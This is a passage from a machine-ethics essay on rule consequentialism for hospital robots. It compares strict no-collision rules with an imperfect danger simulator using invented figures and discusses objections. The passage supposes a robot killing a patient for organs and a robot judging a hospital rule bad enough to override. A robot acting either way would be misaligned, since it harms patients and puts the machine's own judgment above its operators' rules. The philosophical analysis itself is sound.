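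An example with invented figures shows how that could happen. Suppose robots have 100,000 encounters with people, and in 100 of them the person is about to fall. Robots that follow a rule never to collide with anyone let all 100 fall, which adds up to 100 × 10 = 1,000 points of harm on Winfield's scale. Robots with a simulator that detects 99% of the real dangers, but raises a false alarm in 1% of the harmless encounters, let one person fall (10 points), bump into 99 to save them (396 points) and bump into 999 for no reason (3,996 points). Their total is 4,402 points, so the simple rule does far less harm by the consequentialist's own measure.

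If the false alarm rate dropped to 0.1%, the total would be about 806, and the robots with the simulator would do better. Rule consequentialism therefore gives designers a reason to start with strict rules and relax them as prediction improves. Designers can also use it to decide what to measure. They have little evidence yet because, according to Winfield in 2025, there were no ethical robots in real-world use.

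A long-standing objection is that this view leads to rule worship. If only results matter, it seems perverse for a robot to follow a rule when it can be nearly certain that breaking it would save someone. A consequentialist can keep adding exceptions for such cases, but a rule with every useful exception amounts to "do whatever has the best results", and the robot is back to calculating. The reply is that exceptions make a rule harder to check and easier to misapply, and make the robot less predictable to the people nearby, so rule-writers should stop when another exception would do more harm than good. That is sensible advice, although knowing when to stop requires another prediction.

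The view also makes a patient's protection depend on facts that could change. It forbids R1 from killing a patient for organs because people would avoid a hospital that allowed this. That reason would largely disappear if the hospital could keep every such death secret. Someone who thinks the patient has a right not to be killed would say that secrecy makes the killing worse.

Rule consequentialism also does not fully explain why a robot should obey a hospital's mediocre rule. One reason is that nurses can plan around a robot that follows the policy. But some policies are bad enough to outweigh this benefit, and somebody has to judge when. A robot that makes this judgement is predicting consequences again, with all the risks of a poor simulator. Alternatively, a hospital committee can do the consequentialist reasoning, leaving the robot to follow the resulting rules. Bringsjord and colleagues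 proposed this second arrangement for their hospital robots.
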